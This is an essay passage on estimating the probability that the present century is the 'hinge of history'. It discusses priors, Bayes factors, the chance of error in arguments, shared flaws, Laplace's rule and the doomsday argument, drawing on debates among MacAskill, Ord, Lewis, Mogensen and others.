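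Experts missed a real flaw when they judged an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, to be safe. The fear was that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, arguing that cosmic rays have collided at high energies throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Their argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they reported. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in reasoning of this kind. Our planet's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody could be alive on a destroyed planet to observe the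 outcome. The flaw had not concealed any danger, since they still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year after allowing for it.

A hidden flaw could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower than an estimate of 40%, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Likewise, the chance of a flaw can only weaken an argument that something is nearly certain. Ord and colleagues also applied the method to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the risk in the first example would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

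Even an argument as reliable as a good scientific paper, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, would raise the probability of the hinge of history claim from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1%, because the claim was so improbable to begin with. From a prior of 1 in 100 million, the probability would rise to only about 1 in 100,000. On MacAskill's priors, then, adding data or a physical mechanism to the argument would not make the claim probable unless it also made errors far rarer than they are in most published research.

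Some processes do make mistakes that rarely. Yudkowsky pointed out, and Ord and colleagues agreed, that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't judge probabilities below one in a million. Lottery organisers can judge them because they understand their machines and have watched many draws.

### What a stranger's name can prove

Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021) that enormous Bayes factors are common in everyday life. When a stranger asks his name and he answers "Mark Xu", the stranger believes him. Xu generously puts the prior odds that a given person has that name at 1 to a million. If the stranger would now bet at 20 to 1 that the name appears on Xu's driving licence, the answer had a Bayes factor of 20 million, nearly twice the 11 million that MacAskill's lower prior requires. An encyclopedia entry that names a country's capital is similarly strong evidence. Xu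 concludes that people who write out Bayes' rule may settle too readily on middling probabilities because they don't expect evidence to be so strong.

He is right about names. Whether an argument about the future can be equally strong evidence depends on where the factor of 20 million comes from. Suppose that 5% of people give a name that is not on their licence, because they use a nickname or are lying. That error rate alone would limit the factor to 20. But the wrong answers are spread over perhaps a million names, so the chance that someone who is not Mark Xu will say "Mark Xu" is 5% of one in a million, or 1 in 20 million. Most of the strength therefore comes from the spread of wrong answers, which multiplies the factor of 20 by a million.

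A commenter on the post said that he would be much more suspicious if the stranger claimed to be Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore. Even if strangers give false names no more often than before, those false names are not spread evenly, because a joker or a liar is far more likely to choose a famous one. If one false answer in a thousand were "Lee Kuan Yew", the false-positive rate would be 1 in 20,000, and the stranger's answer would raise a prior of one in a million to only about 2%.

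People who are wrong about which century is the hinge of history are quite likely to pick their own, much as a liar is likely to choose a famous name, because the biases MacAskill describes all favour the present. If they instead picked a century at random out of 100,000, hardly any would pick their own, and an argument that pointed to the present would be very strong evidence.

We also know from thousands of introductions how reliable people are about their names, but no reader has judged thousands of arguments about the distant future and then learned which were right. Even a direct answer is weak evidence if a false one would sound the same. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives the example of a stranger who says "no" when asked whether he is evil. Evil people say that too, so the answer has a Bayes factor below 2.

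Xu had conceded a related point in an earlier post. *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule* suggests that evidence is probably not very strong if a person is confused enough about it to work through Bayes' rule explicitly. People accept a stranger's name without this calculation, but they do it for the hinge of history claim because they can't tell how good the arguments are.

Another comment on Xu's post, by Marcello Herreshoff, partly supports the defenders of informal arguments. He observed that making an improbable idea worth considering is much easier than becoming nearly certain of it. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, no licence could make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a name. MacAskill's target of 1 in 10 is well short of certainty, so evidence can often reach it quickly. But evidence does this by picking out one possibility from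 many that would otherwise be just as likely, and mistaken people would pick the present century anyway.

### Ten arguments with one flaw

If the chance of error limits how far a single argument can shift a belief, several arguments together may shift it further. Ten independent arguments, each with a Bayes factor of 3, have a combined factor of 3^10, or 59,049. That would raise the probability of a claim from 1 in 100,000 to about 37%.

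Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the ten arguments share a flaw, such as a false premise, that would make them all look convincing whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is false, there is then at least a 1% chance that all ten will look convincing, so their combined Bayes factor cannot exceed 100. The table assumes that each argument is certain to look convincing if the claim is true, and has a one-in-three chance of doing so if the claim is false and there is no shared flaw.

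| Number of arguments | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 0.1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 26 |
| 5 | 243 | 71 | 196 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.8 | 983 |
| 15 | 14 million | just under 100 | just under 1,000 |

The shared flaw is easy to overlook because it makes almost no difference to any argument examined alone, though it is nearly all that matters when ten are combined. Satvik Beri, a data scientist who commented on Xu's post, thought a major cause of overconfidence was that people add up many small pieces of information and make too little allowance for the connections between them.

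Unanimous agreement can also be a sign of error. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) considered witnesses at police line-ups. In experiments, witnesses picked the culprit about 52% of the time, and the figures implied that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues then supposed that 1% of line-ups are badly biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at these pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and then falls. At a fair line-up, about half of the witnesses would fail to pick even a guilty suspect, so a long run of agreement suggests that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues found the same idea in ancient Jewish law, under which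 a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit.

In the table, more arguments never make the claim less probable, because a true claim is certain to have convincing arguments. Real claims about the distant future are harder to argue for, even when true. If every argument a group produces on such a question supports the same answer, that agreement may be stronger evidence about the group than about the future.

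Two witnesses can also provide stronger evidence together than their separate testimony would suggest. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes an eyewitness whose story would clear a defendant but is odd enough to sound invented. If a second witness who has had no contact with the first tells the same odd story, invention becomes a poor explanation, because two liars would be unlikely to make up the same thing. Here too, the agreement is strong evidence because people could have been wrong in many different ways. When two authors independently conclude that the present is unusually important, their agreement is weaker evidence, because many mistaken people would say the same thing.

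The time of perils view and the value lock-in view combine differently, because each separately supports the hinge of history claim. Suppose for simplicity that either view, if true, would establish the claim. A reader who gives each view a probability of 1% and regards them as independent should then give the claim about 2%, since the second view adds only its own small probability to that of the first.

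Separate arguments for the same conclusion give much stronger support when each one is already reliable. Giddings and Mangano's analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, as Ord and colleagues describe it, gave three arguments that a tiny black hole made there would not destroy the Earth. First, several physical theories imply that the black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that the Earth has survived. Third, if it could somehow lose its charge, any kind that could consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail only once in a million cases. With even a 0.1% chance of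 a mistake common to all three, the chance that all three fail would be about 1 in 1,000.

The best way to strengthen a large set of arguments is therefore to make a shared mistake less likely. Ord and colleagues recommended that other people repeat the calculations independently. They also recommended that one team try to establish the danger while another assesses it impartially, with each team criticising the other's work. In the table's example, halving the chance of a shared flaw from 1% to 0.5% would raise the combined Bayes factor of the ten arguments from about 100 to almost 200. Adding ten more arguments with the same possible flaw would raise it by less than 0.2.

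## How large a change in belief is needed

A Bayes factor of 100 would raise the probability of a claim from 1 in 100 million to only about 1 in a million, but it would raise a probability of 1 in 20 to 84%. Many people who disputed MacAskill's conclusion therefore disputed the prior, and some accepted nearly everything else he said.

### One person among a hundred trillion

MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. If n people ever live, a person chosen at random has an m/n chance of being among the m most influential. The same rule applies to any other quality. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knew nothing else relevant should put their chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

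For the hinge of history claim, MacAskill sets m at a million and estimates n. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. At a billion people per century, far fewer than live now, the total would be 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each star, the total would be a trillion trillion. The prior would be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of drawing three royal flushes in a row. His more cautious figure of 1 in 100 million assumes only a hundred trillion people will ever live.

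That figure, 1 in 100 million, is the product of three probabilities. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so a random member of the hundred trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the first 100 billion. About 1 in 13 of those 100 billion is alive now. And if the million most influential people all live now, they make up only about 1 in 7,700 of the living. This third probability has little to do with history. MacAskill points out that a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot take up today's opportunities to protect the long-run future, however good they are. A reader with money to give, and some idea of where it might help, already has ordinary evidence of being better placed than most people alive. Without the third probability, the prior that the most influential people are alive today is about 1 in 13,000.

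MacAskill's 2019 post calculated its prior with a method he later withdrew. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which made the expected number of future centuries a million, so he set the prior at 1 in a million. Counting only the first tenth of the period raised it to 1 in 100,000. In March 2020 he added a note saying he had stated this wrongly. The prior should be 1/n on the assumption that civilisation lasts n centuries, and the overall prior then depends on how probable each n is.

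The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion centuries and otherwise ends after 100. The expected number of centuries is about a million, but the chance that ours is the most influential is about 1%, because civilisation will probably last only 100 centuries. MacAskill avoids this higher figure by including a vast future in the hinge of history claim. In this example, the chance that civilisation both lasts ten billion centuries and has ours as its most influential is 1 in 100 trillion.

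MacAskill's colleague Andreas Mogensen objected to this definition in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it. But MacAskill's wording implies that humanity does survive, so anyone who knew the claim to be true would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century. Mogensen suggested requiring only that the expected future population be astronomical. The prior is then the average of 1/n over all possible futures, where n is the number of people from now on, and short futures contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior for being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

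Mogensen is right about the wording, but the higher prior is weaker support than it seems for the view that the present is unusually influential. That prior comes almost entirely from the possibility that nobody will live after us. A last generation has no successors to compete with, but it is highly influential in MacAskill's sense only if it could have done something to prevent the end.

### A prior that falls with time

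In the comments on the 2019 post, Toby Ord told MacAskill that his argument depended mostly on his choice of prior. Ord agreed that the evidence was probably too weak to overcome that prior, but he thought MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. He argued that when a period has a beginning but no known end, the prior should fall as one looks further ahead instead of staying level up to an arbitrary cut-off. Also, if value lock-in or extinction happens early, it can't happen later, which makes early centuries more likely to contain the decisive event.

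Ord's model was the rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Ord gave a seminar on it, described it as a simple heuristic for events without precedent. Suppose the decisive event has the same chance of happening in every century, but we have no idea what that chance is and regard every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then:

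P(no event in n centuries) = 1/(n + 1)

P(event first happens in century n + 1) = 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

The second expression is roughly 1/n², so the prior falls steeply as n grows. Dividing the second expression by the first gives 1/(n + 2), the chance that the event happens in the next century if it hasn't happened in the first n centuries.

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of the event this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord preferred a variant, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 and roughly halves the result. He also preferred to measure time in lives instead of years, since a modern century contains far more people than a prehistoric one. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century adds about a twentieth to human history. Measured this way, the chance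 of the event is about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior.

| How the prior is set | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Level, over a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| Level, over 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, counting centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 445 |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 222 |
| Jeffreys prior, counting lives | 2.5% | 4.3 |
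| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 5% | 2.1 |

If Ord's 5% is right, evidence no stronger than the barely significant trial MacAskill used for comparison would raise the probability of the claim above 1 in 10.

MacAskill thought that a prior like this should already have lost most of its credibility. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event, as we have. Ord agreed that this counted against the prior but did not think it quite ruled it out. He had also argued that anyone who gave his prior a fair amount of weight would end up assigning the claim a substantial probability. MacAskill replied that someone who began unsure between several such priors should by now have moved a long way towards those on which the event is very rare. If they began evenly split between Laplace's rule and the view that such events almost never happen,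 2,000 centuries without one would reduce the weight on Laplace's rule to about 1 in 2,002. The chance of a decisive event in the coming century would then be about 1 in 4 million. Ord accepted that mixing priors this way would weaken or remove his point.

But the figure of 1 in 2,001 depends on giving the event an even chance of happening in the first century of human existence, when nobody could have fixed the values of the whole future. Counting in lives removes much of this problem. If each period contains as many lives as the coming century, there have been only about 20 periods so far, and the chance of no event in all of them is 1 in 21 under Laplace's rule and about 1 in 8 with the Jeffreys prior. The same even split then gives the coming century a chance of 0.2% to 0.3%. Ord suggested a similar fix, in which one first decides over what length of time the event would have an even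 chance of happening, then uses the rule only to account for how long it has failed to happen. This is probably the fairest use of the historical record, and it gives a prior thousands of times higher than 1 in 100 million, though far below 5%.

MacAskill also objected that the answer Laplace's rule gives depends on where one starts counting, which could be the origin of our species, the origin of mammals or the industrial revolution. A later writer on the Effective Altruism Forum counted only future centuries, and so gave this one an even chance of being the most influential of them. However, a uniform prior also needs a starting point, as well as an end point. MacAskill's better objection was that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for most superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% probability to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions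 would follow. With only three people, the chances of being the most influential add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one, since one of the three must be. This happens because Laplace's rule is meant for events that may never occur.

Ord replied that he would use the rule only where one occurrence of an event prevents later ones, or where nobody has much idea how many people there will be. Extinction and value lock-in fit that description. Influence in MacAskill's sense fits it less well, because influence depends on knowledge, and a century without any lock-in might still be the most influential.

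Carl Shulman, whom MacAskill credits as a major influence on the paper, proposed testing priors against history. Someone who reasoned as MacAskill does would have thought it very improbable that humanity would reach the Moon in its first million years, or that the first 10,000 years of agriculture would lead to the modern world. Both happened, and Shulman took this as extreme evidence for a less dogmatic prior. Another commenter replied that priors like Ord's would have made it very improbable that these events took so long. The commenter also distinguished the first time something happens from the time it happens most. The first year with anyone named Steve probably comes early in the history of the name, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. Shulman's examples are all first occurrences. They are good evidence that new things happen early, but they bear on influence only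 if the most influential time is also a time of new things, which MacAskill said was the point in question.

### The surprise of being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also accepted that if the prior were as low as MacAskill said, the arguments would be too weak to overcome it. But he thought that if humanity has a vast future, most of the surprise lies in our living so early. Anyone who expects a vast future already believes that we are among the first 100 billion people. If about a tenth of the people who have lived so far are alive today, being in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as living this early.

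Shlegeris gave reasons to expect early times to be influential, regardless of who lives in them. One is that when there were few humans, a volcanic eruption might have killed them all. His other reasons, that people will spread through space and may learn to control dangerous technologies, are the same ones given for the time of perils view.

The size of the future may hardly matter once we account for how early we live. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential people are among the first 100 billion. About 1 in 13 of those is alive now, so the chance that the most influential people are alive now is about 0.8%, whether the future contains a hundred trillion people or a trillion trillion. A larger future lowers the prior, but it makes our being early more surprising in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. This requires the reader to hold the 10% fixed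 as the future grows, and someone who thinks every later generation is another serious candidate for most influential will refuse to. Their disagreement is then about when influence peaks, which people can discuss without estimating the size of the future.

MacAskill makes a similar calculation about economic growth, which he considers the strongest argument for the hinge of history claim. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2%, after 10,000 years it would be producing 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow down long before then, and periods of fast growth must be rare. He says that someone who thinks it 10% likely that the most influential time is one of fast growth should assign at least a 10% probability to our living in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that 10% evenly among 100 centuries gives 0.1% for each, the bottom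 of the range he gave in 2019. Another commenter, who averaged several simple patterns that influence might follow over time, estimated about 2% for the next ten centuries combined, or 0.2% for each.

Shlegeris suggested instead that if being early is so improbable, perhaps we are not early, because the future will be short or because we live in a simulation. The doomsday argument reaches the first of these conclusions, inferring from our place in the sequence of births that few people will come after us. Shlegeris also noticed that a prior against being exceptional is a reason to doubt the case for saving money for later. If investments grow for thousands of years, people at the start of history can do far more good by saving than almost anyone after them, which would make them exceptional too.

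### Gregory Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher and active forecaster, noticed that MacAskill's numbers seemed inconsistent. If the arguments for the time of perils and value lock-in views had a Bayes factor below 100, as the comparison with a trial implied, the working paper's prior would give a posterior of at most about one in a million. Lewis doubted that MacAskill believed this, because it would mean all but dismissing Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's account of AI. He asked MacAskill whether his real estimate was one in a million or 0.1%.

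MacAskill replied that it was 0.1%. He argued that being early, living on a single planet and going through rapid growth should together change the probability enormously. He pointed out that the paper had called such arguments strong and compelling.

Lewis calculated that going from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% takes a Bayes factor of about 100,000. If the arguments about particular dangers contribute a factor of less than 100, these broader considerations must contribute more than 1,000. But they are informal too, and MacAskill calls them "far from watertight". Readers cannot tell whether "compelling" means a factor of 2 or 200. Lewis also asked why, if one set of informal considerations can take the claim more than half of the way from its prior to a substantial probability, anyone should be so sure that another set cannot take it the rest of the way.

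He also accused MacAskill of a bait and switch. When people who worry about AI assess the danger, they take for granted that humanity lives on one planet. MacAskill sets that fact aside to get a tiny prior, then objects that the case for AI risk cannot overcome it, though nobody had claimed that the case could do so on its own.

MacAskill called Lewis's arguments important and, with one day left to edit the paper, made small changes in the direction Lewis wanted. He did not think "bait and switch" was entirely fair, because people have to appreciate how improbable it is to live on a single planet before they can see why living on one might be evidence that they are in a simulation.

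That is a reason to spell out how unusual our position is, but it does not explain why some informal considerations should have a Bayes factor above 1,000 and others below 100. MacAskill could have answered better by pointing out that most of the factor of 100,000 comes from two observations nobody seriously doubts, that we live on one planet and that the economy is growing fast. If humanity has a vast future, these observations rule out nearly all of the people we might have been. The informal part is the judgement that influential people are fairly likely to live in times like ours. If the right probability is 1% rather than 10%, the posterior is ten times too high, a modest error on this scale. The arguments about AI and pathogens contain no comparable observation that would rule out most people who are mistaken about their own importance.

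This answer defends the 0.1%, but only by giving up the required Bayes factor of ten million that made MacAskill's challenge so forceful. To reach 1 in 10, the arguments about particular dangers need a Bayes factor of 111 from 0.1%, or 11 from 1%, the top of his range. A factor of 100 would raise the claim's probability to between 9% and 50%, but a factor of 3 would raise it only to between 0.3% and 2.9%, so the quality of the arguments still matters a great deal. Lewis was right on this point, and the working paper sets far too high a requirement for the arguments.

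The arguments about AI and pathogens also have to show, more specifically, why the decisive time is now and not a few centuries later. MacAskill observes that our descendants may stay on one planet for tens of thousands of years, and that being early in history is about as good a reason to think the next few centuries are decisive as to think this one is. Lewis had pointed out in an earlier comment that the decision to spend or save depends only on the times to which donors can pass on money, which might mean the next thousand years. If all ten of those centuries are equally likely to be the most influential, the prior probability for this one is 1 in 10, the probability MacAskill wanted the evidence to justify. MacAskill replied that it was still improbable that people today, out of everyone who will live in that time, can do the most good.

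MacAskill also expected later generations to know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and could not have known how long humanity might last, so that person would have done better to pass money on to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. Our successors may say the same about us. Mogensen found this unconvincing, partly because earlier people shape everything that later people are able to do. MacAskill's definition excludes whatever earlier people achieve by investing, but it is unclear what counts as investment, since winning more people over to impartial altruism does and changing a society's values apparently does not. Mogensen added that even if spending does more good as time passes, that is no reason to save unless saving has been the better choice all along. The growth of knowledge is still a fair reason to expect that some later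 century will use its money better, though it is little evidence of how many opportunities that century will have.

Lewis thought the procedure was less reliable than it looked. MacAskill's possible priors differ by ten orders of magnitude, and nobody has much practice judging Bayes factors in the thousands. If the final odds could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction, then even with a central estimate of 0.3%, there would be more than a 20% chance that the correct probability was above one half. Lewis preferred to start from an overall judgement based on everything we know, and to treat the large number of future people as a reason to lower it. MacAskill agreed that this was reasonable. An overall judgement is open to the biases that made MacAskill distrust the claim, but so is an estimate built from a tiny prior and a huge correction, because the same person has to estimate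 the correction.

### Ruling out nuclear winter from an armchair

Lewis also worried that very low priors would let people dismiss dangers without investigating them. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Before any scientist had studied this, someone could have dismissed the danger by arguing that if it threatened to end human history, people alive at the time would be among the most influential ever, which was almost impossible. Lewis and Ord compared this reasoning to Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists they need not run an experiment because he can work out from the number of observers which theory is true.

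The objection needs one more step, because MacAskill's hinge of history claim requires a vast future. A person can accept both MacAskill's prior and a serious risk of nuclear winter by concluding that humanity will probably not last long, which Shlegeris thought was the more sensible inference. If nuclear weapons alone pose a risk of perhaps 0.1% per century, and other centuries are no safer, humanity is unlikely to survive more than about a thousand centuries. The figures in MacAskill's original post instead implied an extinction risk of about 1 in a billion in a typical century, although Shlegeris acknowledged that the revised version no longer implied this.

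Even so, MacAskill's prior rules out believing both that nuclear winter could kill everyone this century and that humanity will flourish for millions of years if it survives, a combination many people find quite believable. Whether soot reaches the upper atmosphere is a question for climate science, separate from whether survivors would go on to settle the galaxy. It would be strange if we could rule out the combination by counting possible future people, before investigating either question. Taking into account that we are early largely removes this difficulty, which is another reason to do so before assessing particular dangers.

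### Priors that no evidence could overcome

In 2007, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a rule much like MacAskill's in a discussion with Yudkowsky. In the version of the puzzle in Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle" (2013), a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save a googolplex of lives (10^(10^100)). However improbable the story, the stranger can name a number so large that paying seems worthwhile. Hanson argued that at most about one person in N can be uniquely placed to decide the fate of N others. The prior for being that person should therefore be no more than about 1/N, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. This rule became known as the leverage penalty.

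Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the stranger then snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette of him appeared in the sky. Nothing a human can observe has a Bayes factor anywhere near a googolplex, so a person who applied the penalty would still have to believe the offer was false. They might have to hand over the money anyway, because the number of lives at stake would make up for the tiny probability. Yudkowsky found this an odd state of mind, but he could think of no better prior than one that penalised both leverage and complexity.

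MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million is far less extreme. He compares it to the chance of winning the lottery, and checking a winning ticket provides enough evidence to overcome such odds. But his prior also falls without limit as the possible future grows, which is the feature that Yudkowsky found troubling. Humanity might one day reach eight billion other galaxies. If it filled them as densely as our own, the hinge of history claim would become eight billion times less probable, even though nothing about nuclear weapons or AI would have changed.

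A very low probability also doesn't necessarily rule out acting on a claim. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that it might be right to put significant resources into the projects that would be best if the hinge of history claim were true, whether its probability was 30% or 0.1%. The choice of prior matters more directly for what people should believe about AI or extinction, and so for how much they should save.

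### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

In a series of blog posts in 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended the claim that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He knew that many readers would demand extraordinary evidence for it. In "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", he argued that they could not avoid extraordinary claims by being cautious. Someone who thinks it will take 100,000 years to begin settling the galaxy still believes that we live in a tiny early part of the galaxy's history, while anyone who thinks it will never happen has to be confident that nothing will make it possible over an immense stretch of time.

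In another post, on the burden of proof for forecasts about AI, Karnofsky argued that many signs show this century is unusual, even before one looks closely at AI. Like MacAskill, he considered the speed of economic growth the clearest sign. He therefore thought that a forecast that AI will transform the world this century does not start with a heavy presumption against it.

Lewis was defending this position, and the arithmetic partly supports it. Karnofsky's considerations are largely the ones that raised MacAskill's probability from 1 in 100 million to 0.1%, so anyone who accepts them should not require a Bayes factor of ten million from the arguments about AI. But a century can be unusual without being influential. As MacAskill noted, people living through rapid growth may find it harder to carry out long-term plans because they cannot predict which technologies will disrupt those plans.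 And if growth stays high for another two centuries, those centuries will be as unusual in that respect as ours. The case that this century is especially influential still depends on showing that the decisive technology will arrive soon and that people can affect what happens when it does.

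## The doomsday argument as a test of pure reasoning

People who argue informally about the distant future rarely say how strong they think their arguments are, which is why Lewis could not tell whether "compelling" meant a Bayes factor of 2 or 200. The doomsday argument is an exception, because it yields an exact and huge Bayes factor for the claim that humanity will end comparatively soon. Its only evidence is a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births, which is near 100 billion for anyone alive today. It does not extend a trend or describe anything that might kill us.

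The doomsday argument treats humanity as an urn with an unknown number of balls, and you as a ball drawn from it. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines two urns that look the same, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random, and find that it is number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the draw favours the small urn by a Bayes factor of 100,000 and raises the probability that you chose it from 50% to 99.999%.

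### Two hundred billion people or two hundred trillion

The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, heard about it second-hand and published it in 1989. His version starts from ordinary estimates of the dangers facing humanity and then corrects them.

Suppose for simplicity that only two totals are possible: either 200 billion people will ever live, or 200 trillion will. On the self-sampling assumption, from which MacAskill also took his prior, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 divided by the total. So the Bayes factor in favour of the smaller total is:

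(1 ÷ 200 billion) ÷ (1 ÷ 200 trillion) = 1,000

If you had studied nuclear weapons, pandemics and the other dangers and given the smaller total a probability of 1%, the argument would raise that probability to about 91%. Your odds would go from 1 to 99 to 1,000 to 99. In Bostrom's example, the probability rises from 5% to 98%.

Every birth rank up to 200 billion gives the same factor, because somebody has that rank on either hypothesis. Your rank is strong evidence only because you could have had so many other ranks if the total were larger, much as a stranger's name is strong evidence because they could have given so many other names. The factor therefore grows with the size of the rival future. Your birth rank favours a total of 200 billion people over a total of a trillion trillion, MacAskill's figure for a partly settled galaxy, by a factor of 5 trillion, and no informal argument for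 the hinge of history claim comes with a comparable figure.

Leslie offered the argument as a reason to revise an estimate of risk. Someone who began extremely confident that humanity would last could remain fairly confident, and people could still act to reduce the danger. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and raised it to 40% after considering the dangers in the light of the argument. That revision takes a Bayes factor of about 13, much smaller than a thousandfold.

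One of his reasons for caution was that the world is probably indeterministic. If nothing yet settles how many people will live, humanity is unlike an urn, which already holds a definite number of balls when somebody draws one. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) mentioned a weakened form of the argument that allows for this. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (2008) conceded that in an indeterministic world the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion.

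The factor of 1,000 also depends on comparing two very different totals. The critics Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver instead treated every total up to about 2 trillion as equally likely, and thought this made the argument harmless. Bostrom replied in the next chapter of his book, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, that even in their example the expected number of people falls by more than 40%, which is a substantial change but would not lead anyone to expect extinction soon.

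### Gott's interval

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, found a version of the argument independently and published it in the journal *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). It concerns how long things last. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, explains that if you observe something at a moment that is not special, that moment has a 95% chance of falling outside both the first fortieth and the last fortieth of the thing's existence. When one fortieth is over, its future is 39 times as long as its past. When only one fortieth remains, its future is one thirty-ninth of its past. With 95% probability, then:

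past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

Our species is about 200,000 years old, so the formula gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Leslie told people how far to move a probability they already had, whereas Gott's formula produces a probability without using any information about the dangers. If we apply it to births, with 100 billion so far, the chance that at least 200 trillion people will ever live is 100 billion ÷ 200 trillion, or 1 in 2,000. The result would be the same if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. Gott showed that the same limits follow from Bayes' rule if the prior for each possible total n is proportional to 1/n, which statisticians sometimes use when they know almost nothing about the size of a quantity. The formula therefore does have a prior, which is the same for every quantity it is applied to.

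Gott tested his formula on the 44 plays and musicals that were running on and off Broadway the day his 1993 paper came out. By the time of his 2007 paper, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. He also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power that day. Its predictions were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case still open.

These results are good, but they are for whole batches of things observed on an arbitrary date. The formula can do very badly for a particular thing that we know more about. For example, it gives a week-old baby a 97.5% chance of dying within the next 39 weeks. Gott's figures for Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days, show how much other knowledge helps. The formula gave Clinton between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days by using the constitutional limit of two terms and the record of earlier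 presidents, and Clinton served 2,795 more.

Gott answered that we have no records of other intelligent species, so his formula may be the best way we have to estimate how long humanity will last. Bostrom replied that we have plenty of other relevant information about humanity's prospects. A conspirator with a truck full of explosives and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate how long it will last from its age. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, likewise found some truth in the formula but not the universal predictive power that Gott claimed. Bostrom and Caves are right about humanity, since even rough knowledge of asteroids and weapons is better than none.

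The result also depends on whether one counts years or births. If one counts years, the formula gives humanity a 0.05% chance of ending within the next century. If births continue at roughly their present rate of 130 million a year, the next century will add 13 billion people to the 100 billion born so far. Counting births then gives a chance of about 12% that humanity will end before they have all been born. Bostrom argued for counting births, because the population has grown so much that a random person is more likely to live late in history than early. Anyone who relies on the self-sampling assumption has to agree, since it is a rule about people, not years.

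### The rule that cancels the argument

Many of the argument's critics think it leaves out half the evidence. They say you should take into account that you were born at all before asking what your birth rank is. If 200 trillion people will ever live, you have a thousand times as many opportunities to exist as you would if only 200 billion will. Under the self-indication assumption, which makes this reasoning a general rule, the fact that you exist favours a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies, other things equal.

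In the example, this exactly undoes the effect of the birth rank:

| Stage | Odds, smaller total to larger | Probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from known dangers | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| After taking your existence into account | 1 to 99,000 | 0.001% |
| After taking your birth rank into account | 1 to 99 | 1% |

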